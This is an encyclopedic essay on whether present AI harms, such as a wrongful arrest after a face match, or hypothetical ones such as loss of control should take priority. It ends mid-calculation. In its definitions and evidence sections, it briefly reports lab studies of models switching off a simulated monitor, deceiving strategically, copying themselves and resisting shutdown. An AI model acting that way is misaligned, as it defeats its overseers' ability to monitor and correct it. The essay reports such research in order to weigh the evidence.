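# Present and hypothetical harms from machine learning: the dispute over which should come first

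## What is meant by present and hypothetical harms

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns its behaviour from data. Employers, courts, hospitals, police forces and hundreds of millions of private individuals use such software. Researchers who study its dangers disagree about which should come first. Some prioritise the damage it has already done, while others worry most about disasters that more advanced software might cause.

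The arrest of Angela Lipps is an example of a present harm. In July 2025 officers arrested Lipps, who was 50, outside her home in Tennessee over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state where she says she had never been. ABC News reported her lawsuit's account in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). A police investigator in West Fargo had used facial recognition software, which compares a face with a large collection of pictures, on the photo from a suspect's fake identity card. The software returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible match, and a detective in neighbouring Fargo sought a warrant. Lipps spent about six months in custody, part of it while Tennessee dealt with alleged probation violations from an older, unrelated matter. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of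 the thefts. By then she had lost her home and car. She is suing for $10 million.

Both people and software failed in this case. Fargo police later acknowledged errors, as FOX 9 reported in *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* (2026), and the police chief at the time said detectives had wrongly assumed that surveillance photos of the thief had been included in the search with the fake card. According to the lawsuit, as reported by Biometric Update in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, local policies forbid officers to rely on a face match alone. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

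Loss of control is the usual example of a disaster that has not happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, defines it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think that human extinction could follow. Others find such outcomes implausible because they expect that systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concludes that no system at that time could cause loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, covers newer experiments on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, but treats them as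 evidence about component abilities rather than full loss of control.

The disputed claim is that harms like Lipps's arrest are real and pressing, that warnings like those about loss of control are speculation, and that attention, money and regulation should therefore go to addressing those harms.

### Systems, harms and risks

A learning system is software that gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers collect many examples, such as hospital records and patient outcomes, and an automatic procedure adjusts the software until its outputs fit them. Because nobody writes the software's rules by hand, it can go wrong in ways that nobody chose. In *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016) described a system that was generally good at predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. But it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The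 hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care, and the software classed them as low risk.

A deployed system is a learning system in real use, such as the face matcher in West Fargo, that affects people outside its developer's tests. The same model can be sold to the public and studied in a laboratory, so it matters where a reported behaviour occurred. Researchers have told models to reach a goal "at all costs" and watched them switch off a simulated monitor. This is evidence about the models, but nobody was harmed.

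Present harm is damage that has already happened and is linked to a deployed system. Hypothetical harm is damage that someone has predicted but that has not happened yet, whether every expert expects it next year or every expert thinks it absurd. A hypothetical harm can involve an existing system. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That harm was still hypothetical after the companies released the models.

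Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a large disaster, such as mass death, and existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish "risk" from "harm". In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) cite a Microsoft classification that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe causes no harm until something fails, and a Google DeepMind paper that uses the two words interchangeably. (Their own definition of risks, as bad effects that *will* occur, is too strong, because many risks never lead to harm.) They suspect that companies prefer the word "risk" because it draws attention away from damage for which someone might be held responsible, but they give no examples of this motive.

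### The two communities

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one focused on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other on less certain ones such as systems with broad superhuman ability. They are usually called the AI ethics community, known for work on injustice and documented harms, and the AI safety community, known for work on risks from increasingly capable systems. People disagree, however, about how much the word "safety" should cover. The groups overlap, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it a mistake to see the groups' concerns as disconnected.

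Still, the division affects which harms institutions cover. The first edition of the international safety report, in January 2025, dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dropped all of these to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and left the rest to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. Yet those emerging risks include fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, all of which already have documented victims. A good part of the report therefore does not fit a division in which "safety" means future harms and "ethics" means present ones.

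### Four dimensions

People on both sides commonly talk of "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that these labels mix several things, sometimes within a single definition. One guide to careers in AI policy, for instance, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. Prunkl and Whittlestone pulled the labels apart into four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

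- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current systems or with much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come at once or much later.
- Certainty: whether the effects are fairly certain and well understood, or uncertain and speculative.
- Extremity: whether to look at effects of every size, or to give priority to those that may be very large.

Capabilities and impacts both concern time and are easy to confuse. Certainty and extremity are more like motives. Someone who wants certainty will tend to study current systems, while someone who wants to prevent the worst harms will usually have to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this tension was perhaps a central driver of the divide.

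Four examples, placed roughly, show how the dimensions separate.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | Current | Immediate | High | Grave for one person; over a dozen known cases |
| Fewer jobs for early-career workers | Current | Under way, over years | Disputed | Whole occupations |
| Weaker critical thinking through reliance on AI tools | Current | Slow, perhaps lasting | Early evidence only | Slight for each person, very many people |
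| Loss of control | More advanced | Later, timing disputed | Low; experts divided | Up to human extinction |

Only the arrest is present, certain and small, and only loss of control is none of these. The examples in between, such as job losses, are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found that since late 2022 employment had fallen for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations but had held steady or grown for their older colleagues. If AI is the cause, this harm is present and far from small. But it is not certain, so a critic who dismisses loss of control for lack of proof should be somewhat uneasy about citing it.

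The labels most obscure the possible harm to critical thinking. The systems are ordinary products, and the damage, if there is any, builds up over years of relying on them. Companion chatbots may work in a similar way. By early 2026 they had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of growing loneliness. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave earlier examples: injustices that today's algorithms might fix in place for generations, and privacy norms that shift as companies gather more data. These issues are near-term in capabilities and long-term in impacts, and the two researchers feared that nobody would work on them if the field split into two camps.

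None of this settles where a given issue belongs. Anyone who places loss of control far along the capabilities scale is judging how far today's systems fall short of the capabilities it would require, and people who disagree about priorities often disagree about that.

### Three claims that travel together

The sentence "present harms are real, future harms are speculation" contains at least three claims. They need different kinds of support, and a person can accept some without accepting the others.

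Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that present harms exist, though people can still argue about how many there are and how much the software is to blame for each.

Another claim is that present harms deserve priority. A list of incidents cannot prove this by itself, because priority is a comparison and depends on values. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention two moral views that would favour putting present harms first: that we owe more to people alive now than to future people, and that the worst off should come first. Somebody who holds the second view may choose to work on social justice however likely a later catastrophe is. Priority also depends on factual beliefs, above all about how fast AI will advance and whether anything done today could make a later disaster less likely.

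The remaining claim is that future harms are mere speculation. This can mean that the harms have not happened, which is true of all hypothetical harms by definition and so uninformative, or that there is no evidence for them, which can be checked. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence for loss of control. It covers 19 recent experimental studies and eight properties that a system might need to escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. For each study, three raters judged whether the test measured the property, whether it covered the property's full range, and whether the result would carry over to real use.

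Uuk and colleagues' overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. Most of the eight properties received this grade, with strategic deception having the broadest support. The evidence for self-copying was mixed, and the evidence leaned against situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. No study did well on the question of real use. Uuk and colleagues also admit that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results, and that even this sample supported only a "weakly plausible" verdict.

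There is some evidence for hypothetical harms, so calling them speculative is fair only in the sense that the evidence is thin and comes mostly from artificial settings. Even that criticism needs two qualifications. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier and are already a generation behind the best. And good evidence from real conditions may never exist for the most dangerous abilities, since no responsible researcher would let a system try to escape in the real world to see whether it can. The kind of proof that exists for wrongful arrests could, in this case, come only from an actual accident.

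People conflate the claim that future harms are mere speculation with the claim that present harms should come first. If the first claim were true, there would be little to weigh against present harms, and the second would follow almost automatically. Without that premise, people who want to put present harms first have to argue for it, and some do so while taking catastrophe seriously.

### How the contrast arose

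People have worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans since the field of AI began. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. After early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to regard talk of the far future as bad for their reputation. Then, within a few years of each other, learning systems suddenly became much better and spread into daily life, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) restated the old worry in a new, sober form.

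The best-known retort came from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. The longer version, quoted in a forum post called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), is milder than its reputation. Ng allowed that crowding on Mars might one day be a serious problem and held only that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." His argument was about timing and had nothing to do with present harms. It relied on a guess that the trouble was hundreds or thousands of years away. That guess looks weaker now, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern".

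In a 2016 newspaper article, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called fear of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", by which she meant sexism, racism and other discrimination built into algorithms. That October, after helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, Crawford and Calo made the case at more length. They wrote that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using these systems, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on people. In Chicago, the police had used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made those people more likely to be targeted by police and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study such systems in their social setting at every stage, from conception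 to regulation. They also added a claim to the three above, that fears about the future were drawing researchers' attention away from present problems.

The same month, Baum (2016), a researcher on global catastrophes, described AI experts as split between those who wanted action against superintelligence now, however distant it might be, and those who thought the fear speculative and premature. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two groups "futurists", who think attention should go to radically transformative long-term AI, and "presentists", who think it should go to existing and near-term AI. Baum wanted to reconcile them, and his account of their motives is more useful than the names. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence, while others believe that future lives count as much as present ones.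 The presentists are just as mixed, and opposition to the futurists is mainly what unites the engineers who dislike unscientific talk about their field with the critics, like Crawford, of what the field is selling.

The argument reached the general public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) quotes its complaint of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. The institute lists 31,810 signatures. The letter named both present and hypothetical dangers, from propaganda and the automation of jobs to loss of control over civilisation, but the pause would not affect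 systems already on the market, as the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made clear. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and others objected that the letter focused on a science-fiction scenario at the expense of current problems. In October the institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published another letter, with "both present harms and emerging threats" in its title.

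The Statement on AI Risk came between the two letters. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics replied that scientists should deal with the known risks, and Gebru distrusted warnings from people who had invested billions in the companies concerned. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered that bias and misinformation were urgent too and that societies can manage several risks at once. In September 2026 people were again arguing about whether societies were doing so with AI.

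## The case for putting present harms first

The March 2023 pause letter cited work by some of its best-known critics. In 2021 they had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. A stochastic parrot strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Three days after the letter appeared, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, published their reply.

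They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media. But they accused it of ignoring three kinds of harm already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media spreading prejudice and polluting information, and power becoming concentrated among a few people. They attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a central moral task. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

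The editors of *Nature* made a similar argument that June in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". So did Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight for people whom algorithms have discriminated against. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", then made the case in a *Scientific American* article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". When the dispute intensified again in September 2026, Gebru and another AI researcher, Sara Hooker, restated parts of the case.

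These writers make five arguments, often several in the same paragraph. They are worth separating because a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Known harms need no forecast

In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini wrote that software that identifies the wrong suspect and cars that fail to track pedestrians can already endanger people's lives. She concluded that such systems are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real."

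People who would put present harms first reason that these harms have certainly happened, that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and that people with limited money and attention should act on what they know.

Events in September 2026 showed why critics complain that there is no method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable", as Prospect reported. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objected that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities. Big Technology's *It's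 Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* called them guesswork that looks like mathematics because it is given as a percentage. Hooker, who used to work with Google and co-founded the company Adaption, told NDTV that extinction was not a credible risk. She recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had thought the early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and said it now seems "a quaint memory".

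Buolamwini's "because" is the weak point, since a more certain harm isn't necessarily a larger one. Suppose that one system will certainly kill 1,000 people and that another has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing ten million. The second has an expected toll of 10,000, ten times as high. A critic can answer that the true chance might just as well be one in a billion, which would bring the expected toll down to a hundredth of a death. That is fair, but it means only that the ranking depends on a probability nobody knows. An unknown probability isn't necessarily small, and Big Technology's article, despite its scorn for percentages, still calls it unwise to discount the fears completely. The false alarm over GPT-2 is a reason to trust the people who raised it a little less, but it is weak evidence about far more capable models.

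Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, goes further and calls the predicted catastrophe "unfalsifiable", since nobody can disprove something that has not happened yet. But she also cites predictions that people did check, such as Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's about self-driving cars. Her examples support a narrower and better complaint, that some of the people now forecasting disaster have made bad predictions before.

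Work on present harms also depends on forecasting. A new rule on face matching can't give Angela Lipps back her months in custody. It can only prevent later wrongful arrests, so the case for it rests on a prediction that there will be more. That prediction is much safer than a prediction of extinction, because such arrests keep happening in similar ways. People who work on preventing them can be fairly sure that the problem is real, and surer than anyone working on extinction can be.

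### Living victims have claims of justice

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The DAIR statement lists people she might have had in mind: immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of generative systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who cannot pay their bills.

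This argument rests on moral premises. People injured by a system have a claim on whoever built or used it, they tend to have little power to press that claim, and it is unjust to make them wait because others may be in danger later.

In The Indian Express' *'Ethics precedes regulation'* (February 2026), Mitchell said the burden falls unevenly because marginalised groups appear less often in the training data, so models predict their needs less well. She gave the example of health care, where she said systems fail more often for women, and for Black women in particular in the United States. Buolamwini calls the people whom AI systems harm "the excoded". When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about existential risk, she said the risk that concerned her was being excoded, which includes slow deaths from lack of health care, housing or economic opportunity.

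The best reply is that the people at risk from a catastrophe are also alive now. Coxon was talking about this decade, and a disaster that soon would kill the gig workers and immigrants on DAIR's list along with everybody else. The argument therefore works well against a longtermist who would neglect today's poor for the sake of trillions of possible descendants, but not against someone who expects the disaster soon.

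Redress is a separate issue. If a city wrongly jailed Lipps, it owes her compensation, and it owes no less because the same money might save more lives in pandemic research. This part of the argument seems right whatever the odds of extinction, but it covers only what wrongdoers owe their victims. A charity or research council that has wronged nobody can accept it and still not know how to divide its budget.

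### Work on existing systems can be checked

In this field, an audit is a test of how well a system performs on different groups of people. When Buolamwini took audit results to well-known technology companies, she repeatedly found that the companies did not know their products' limits. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she recounts that US companies later stepped back from selling face recognition to the police and more than half a dozen cities restricted its use. She also told IEEE Spectrum that Facebook deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over claims that it had collected face data without consent. Researchers can count results like these, but they cannot count the catastrophes that their work prevented.

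Proponents of this view argue that research improves when researchers can check their ideas against evidence and correct them, and that only existing systems provide that evidence. They conclude that effort should go where people can tell whether it helps.

Hanna and Bender also attacked the quality of the other side's evidence. They wrote that too much of it is "junk science" that cannot be reproduced, is shielded by trade secrets and relies on tests that do not measure what they should. One of their examples was OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data. Outsiders could not check the claim because OpenAI would not describe the data. Gebru was still making the same complaint in 2026, when she called the field "corporate-driven and sloppy" in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* and said that researchers ignore even the rule against testing a model on the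 examples it learned from.

This criticism is serious, but it concerns how people do the research, and better tests would answer it. Preferring whatever is easy to measure is also risky, because the problems that are easiest to measure may not be the worst. Waiting for results is no use for one kind of disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

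Being able to check a result does not guarantee that it will be good. Buolamwini told The Markup that government agencies were adopting more face recognition despite ample evidence of discrimination. Officers arrested Lipps years after the first audits.

Still, this argument may be the most useful of the five to people who disagree with its conclusion, because it gives them a reason to prefer experiments on real models to speculation about imaginary ones. Brauner and Chan (2023), who take both kinds of harm seriously, suggest in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that audits like those that exposed bias in face recognition could also catch the failures of later systems.

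### Naming a present harm shows who is accountable

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides this by making software look responsible for the harm. Burrell agreed that executives who warn of AI's enormous power direct attention to the machine and away from the wealth and power they stand to gain from it. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology.

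The argument has three premises: every present harm results from a person's or organisation's choice to build or use a system, the law can hold people and organisations responsible but not software, and stories about rogue machines draw attention away from the people responsible.

Some critics go further, making what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. If AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as greed, carelessness and gullibility, then reducing those failings reduces the danger. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway, so these critics conclude that hardly anybody needs to study machines taking over.

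Swoboda and colleagues object, with good reason, that researchers working separately, none of them reckless, might together produce something dangerous. If a defender counts the failure to foresee this as a human failing, then every technological accident involves one, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. To find out which failings matter most, somebody has to study the disasters they might lead to.

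The simpler claim about accountability is also overstated. Warnings of catastrophe can assign blame, as when Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It is not always clear who is to blame for a present harm. Two police forces and a software company all played a part in Lipps's case, and if AI is behind the fall in jobs for young workers, it is hard to say whom they should sue. Liability also takes effect after the damage is done, so it would be a poor remedy for a disaster that destroyed the courts.

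The critics have established a good habit for everyone in the dispute. Claims such as "AI discriminates" or "AI may escape control" should lead readers to ask which company trained the system and who decided to use it.

### Companies gain when debate moves to the future

According to Swoboda and colleagues, the *Nature* editorial gave two reasons for thinking doomsday talk harmful. Such talk encourages nations to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues more bluntly that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

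In an interview on 1 October 2026, two days after President Trump and leading AI executives signed voluntary safety standards, Gebru said that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves in order to avoid liability under existing laws (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman, 2026). She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Burrell had noticed something similar in 2023, when Altman signed the statement on extinction shortly after suggesting that European rules on copyright, privacy and other present concerns might drive OpenAI out of Europe.

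Several critics also doubt that the executives believe their own warnings. Buolamwini wrote in the same book extract that if they believe their products could end humanity, they could show it by not releasing them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan said that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once.

None of this bears on whether the warning is true, since people can profit from fear of a real danger. The charge of insincerity isn't decisive either, because an executive may fear the technology and also think that stopping alone would just hand it to a rival. Hooker rejects this excuse, saying that nobody can demand that things stop while claiming to be the only one responsible enough to keep going. But an executive who makes a self-serving excuse may still be afraid of the technology.

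The motive for warning of extinction is less clear than the critics suppose. Big Technology argues that such warnings are terrible marketing, since they encourage politicians to pause data centres just when OpenAI and Anthropic need growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. It concedes that speaking out can help the speaker's career. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups, wanting AI left unregulated, have been promoting the story that safety warnings are a ploy. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that ChatGPT's success explains the surge of investment more simply than talk of extinction does. They found the claim that such talk distracts from present harms largely unsupported, though one of them, Risto Uuk, works for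 the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Data are needed to establish whether attention actually shifts.

So the argument from motive is a good reason not to let AI companies write the rules for either kind of harm, or judge their own compliance, but it doesn't help much in deciding which harm is larger.

### Rejecting the risk and ranking it lower

Hanna and Bender dismiss the risk of extinction as imaginary, a "fantasy of all-powerful machines", rather than just ranking it second. Bender and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors used similar words in 2023, and one of them, Gebru, still considered the claims overblown in 2026. Hooker also rejects the extinction risk but accepts other serious risks, including misinformation and software agents with access to bank accounts.

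Others rank the risk lower without rejecting it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent problems, but says it is crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat. Buolamwini is closer to this group than her best-known sentences suggest, since she wrote that she was not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems. The *Nature* editorial is harder to place. Price and Connelly (2023), who thought it irresponsible, say in *Nature and the Machines* that it concluded that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive, which is different from saying that they are false. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editorial dismissed the concern without engaging with it.

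The difference matters because people who reject extinction risk outright usually have a low opinion of the technology. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions at random, and denied that they could reason. That position has become much harder to defend since, and by September 2026 Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, was urging readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Singal, in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, thinks that Bender and Hanna let moral outrage bias their judgement of how useful AI is. Someone who only ranks extinction lower does not have to believe that AI is useless, because the claims of Lipps or of an underpaid data worker do not depend on how clever the software is.

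### What they ask for

Most of the demands concern companies rather than models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors want people always to know when they are looking at synthetic media, and developers to disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also want developers to be accountable for their products' output, regulation to prevent exploitative labour practices, and the people most affected to have a say. *Nature*'s editors made a modest version of that last demand, urging the organisers of the forthcoming British summit on AI to invite researchers who study harms and representatives of communities at risk.

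People who put present harms first often bring up data workers, because chatbots' safety features depend on them. Hanna and Bender describe gig workers and contractors who label toxic material so that a system can learn to withhold it, work that is repetitive, often traumatic and badly paid. They ask policymakers to rely on scholarship that investigates such harms. Gebru wants AI research to be funded by sources other than corporations or the military.

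Buolamwini asks companies to document the data behind their systems and how the systems perform in different settings. MIT News quotes her call for "pathways for redress" for people harmed by AI systems. She also defends the option of abandoning a tool, even one already in use, and supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

In the United States, much of the argument is about keeping existing laws. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told a congressional committee that the harms of AI were "no longer speculative", citing fraud, workplace surveillance and sexual images of children. It opposed proposals to override state AI laws and to give developers broad immunity. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for workers to organise and for a "zero-trust" approach to AI policy.

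Hooker worries instead about who gets access to AI and who gets to build it. She fears that a slowdown agreed among a few large companies would let them set the pace for everyone else. She also thinks the slowdown would have little practical effect, because people already have very capable models.

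## The case for putting severe future harms first

People who put severe future harms first argue that some possible disasters are so large that preventing them matters more than reducing present harms, even if the disasters will probably never happen.

Geoffrey Hinton stated this ranking bluntly in May 2023, just after leaving Google to warn about AI. A CNN interviewer asked him about Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the paper "Stochastic Parrots". Hinton said her group's concerns were different and not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over (quoted in West Hawaii Today, 2023).

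Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former organiser of protests at Google, called the remark "stunning" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said the present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, and are existential for them even if not for Hinton. She also complained that Hinton had not supported colleagues who took risks to speak out at Google, and Margaret Mitchell made a similar complaint in Fortune (2023). Mohammad Hosseini, the Northwestern University researcher who wrote the West Hawaii Today article, found Hinton's warning vague. Gebru and her co-authors had made specific recommendations, such as weighing a model's environmental impact and financial cost first, while Hinton was not sure that anyone could solve the problem of takeover. Even two research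 fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had coordinated the Statement on AI Risk, wrote in The Boston Globe that people should avoid such rhetoric.

In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Hinton agreed that society must urgently confront bias and discrimination, but he still thought that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was the more serious threat to humanity. He had told PBS in May that he wanted to talk about takeover, and that many other people were already talking about the other risks.

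Part of this dispute is about the word "existential". Whittaker applied it to harms that threaten particular people's lives and livelihoods, while Hinton used it for threats to humanity as a whole. In Hinton's sense, existential harms rank first almost by definition, but only by size. People deciding what to work on also need to know how likely each harm is and how much their work would reduce it.

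### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defended a rule of risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offered the title as a slogan for the rule, hoping people would remember it as easily as "correlation is not causation".

The rule is based on how bad different mistakes would be. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack cases, because missing a real heart attack is far worse than a false alarm. A criminal court instead lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. If AI might kill everybody, wrongly dismissing the danger is the worse mistake, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it.

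Price was criticizing the *Nature* editorial against doomsday talk. He argued that its authors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the risk so confidently when leading computer scientists such as Stuart Russell were worried, though he did not claim to know they were wrong. He was also unimpressed by their suspicions about motives, since people who warn of danger usually annoy someone with an interest in continuing the activity. He called the editorial's dismissiveness "little short of reckless" and asked why people could not care about both kinds of risk.

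His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had written a memo six months earlier warning of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected.

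The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Yet about 1 in 25 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper's account of a later NASA analysis, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

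Challenger is an imperfect guide to AI. Price concedes that Boisjoly's group had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the systems that AI researchers fear. The engineers also had physical evidence that hot gas had eroded the seals on previous flights. And people remember Challenger because the warning came true, while they forget warnings that came to nothing, so one famous case is little evidence of how often such warnings are right. It does show how an organisation can come to believe a comforting number that has almost no basis.

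Price suggests commercial aviation as a comparison for deciding how much risk to accept from a technology that could end the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit, since an airliner carries a few hundred people, not eight billion. The comparison is loose because it isn't clear what counts as one flight in the case of AI. It could be a new model, or a year of using all models.

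The principle also can't establish on its own that severe future harms should come first, as some of its supporters need it to. It helps people judge when a risk is too serious to ignore, but the wrongful arrests and faulty medical predictions described in the last section are too serious to ignore as well. Deciding which harms should come first requires comparing them.

### A comparison with invented numbers

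Suppose a deployed system contributes to 1,000 deaths a year, and a programme of audits and stricter rules would prevent 20% of them. The programme would then prevent 200 deaths a year, or 2,000 over ten years.

Suppose also that, with probability *p*, a future system will cause a disaster that kills a million people. Another programme, which costs the same, would cut that probability by a fraction *r*. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 5%, for instance, the programme lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.5%. On average, it averts *p* × *r* × 1,000,000 deaths.

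The two programmes are equally good when that number is 2,000, which means when *p* × *r* = 0.002.

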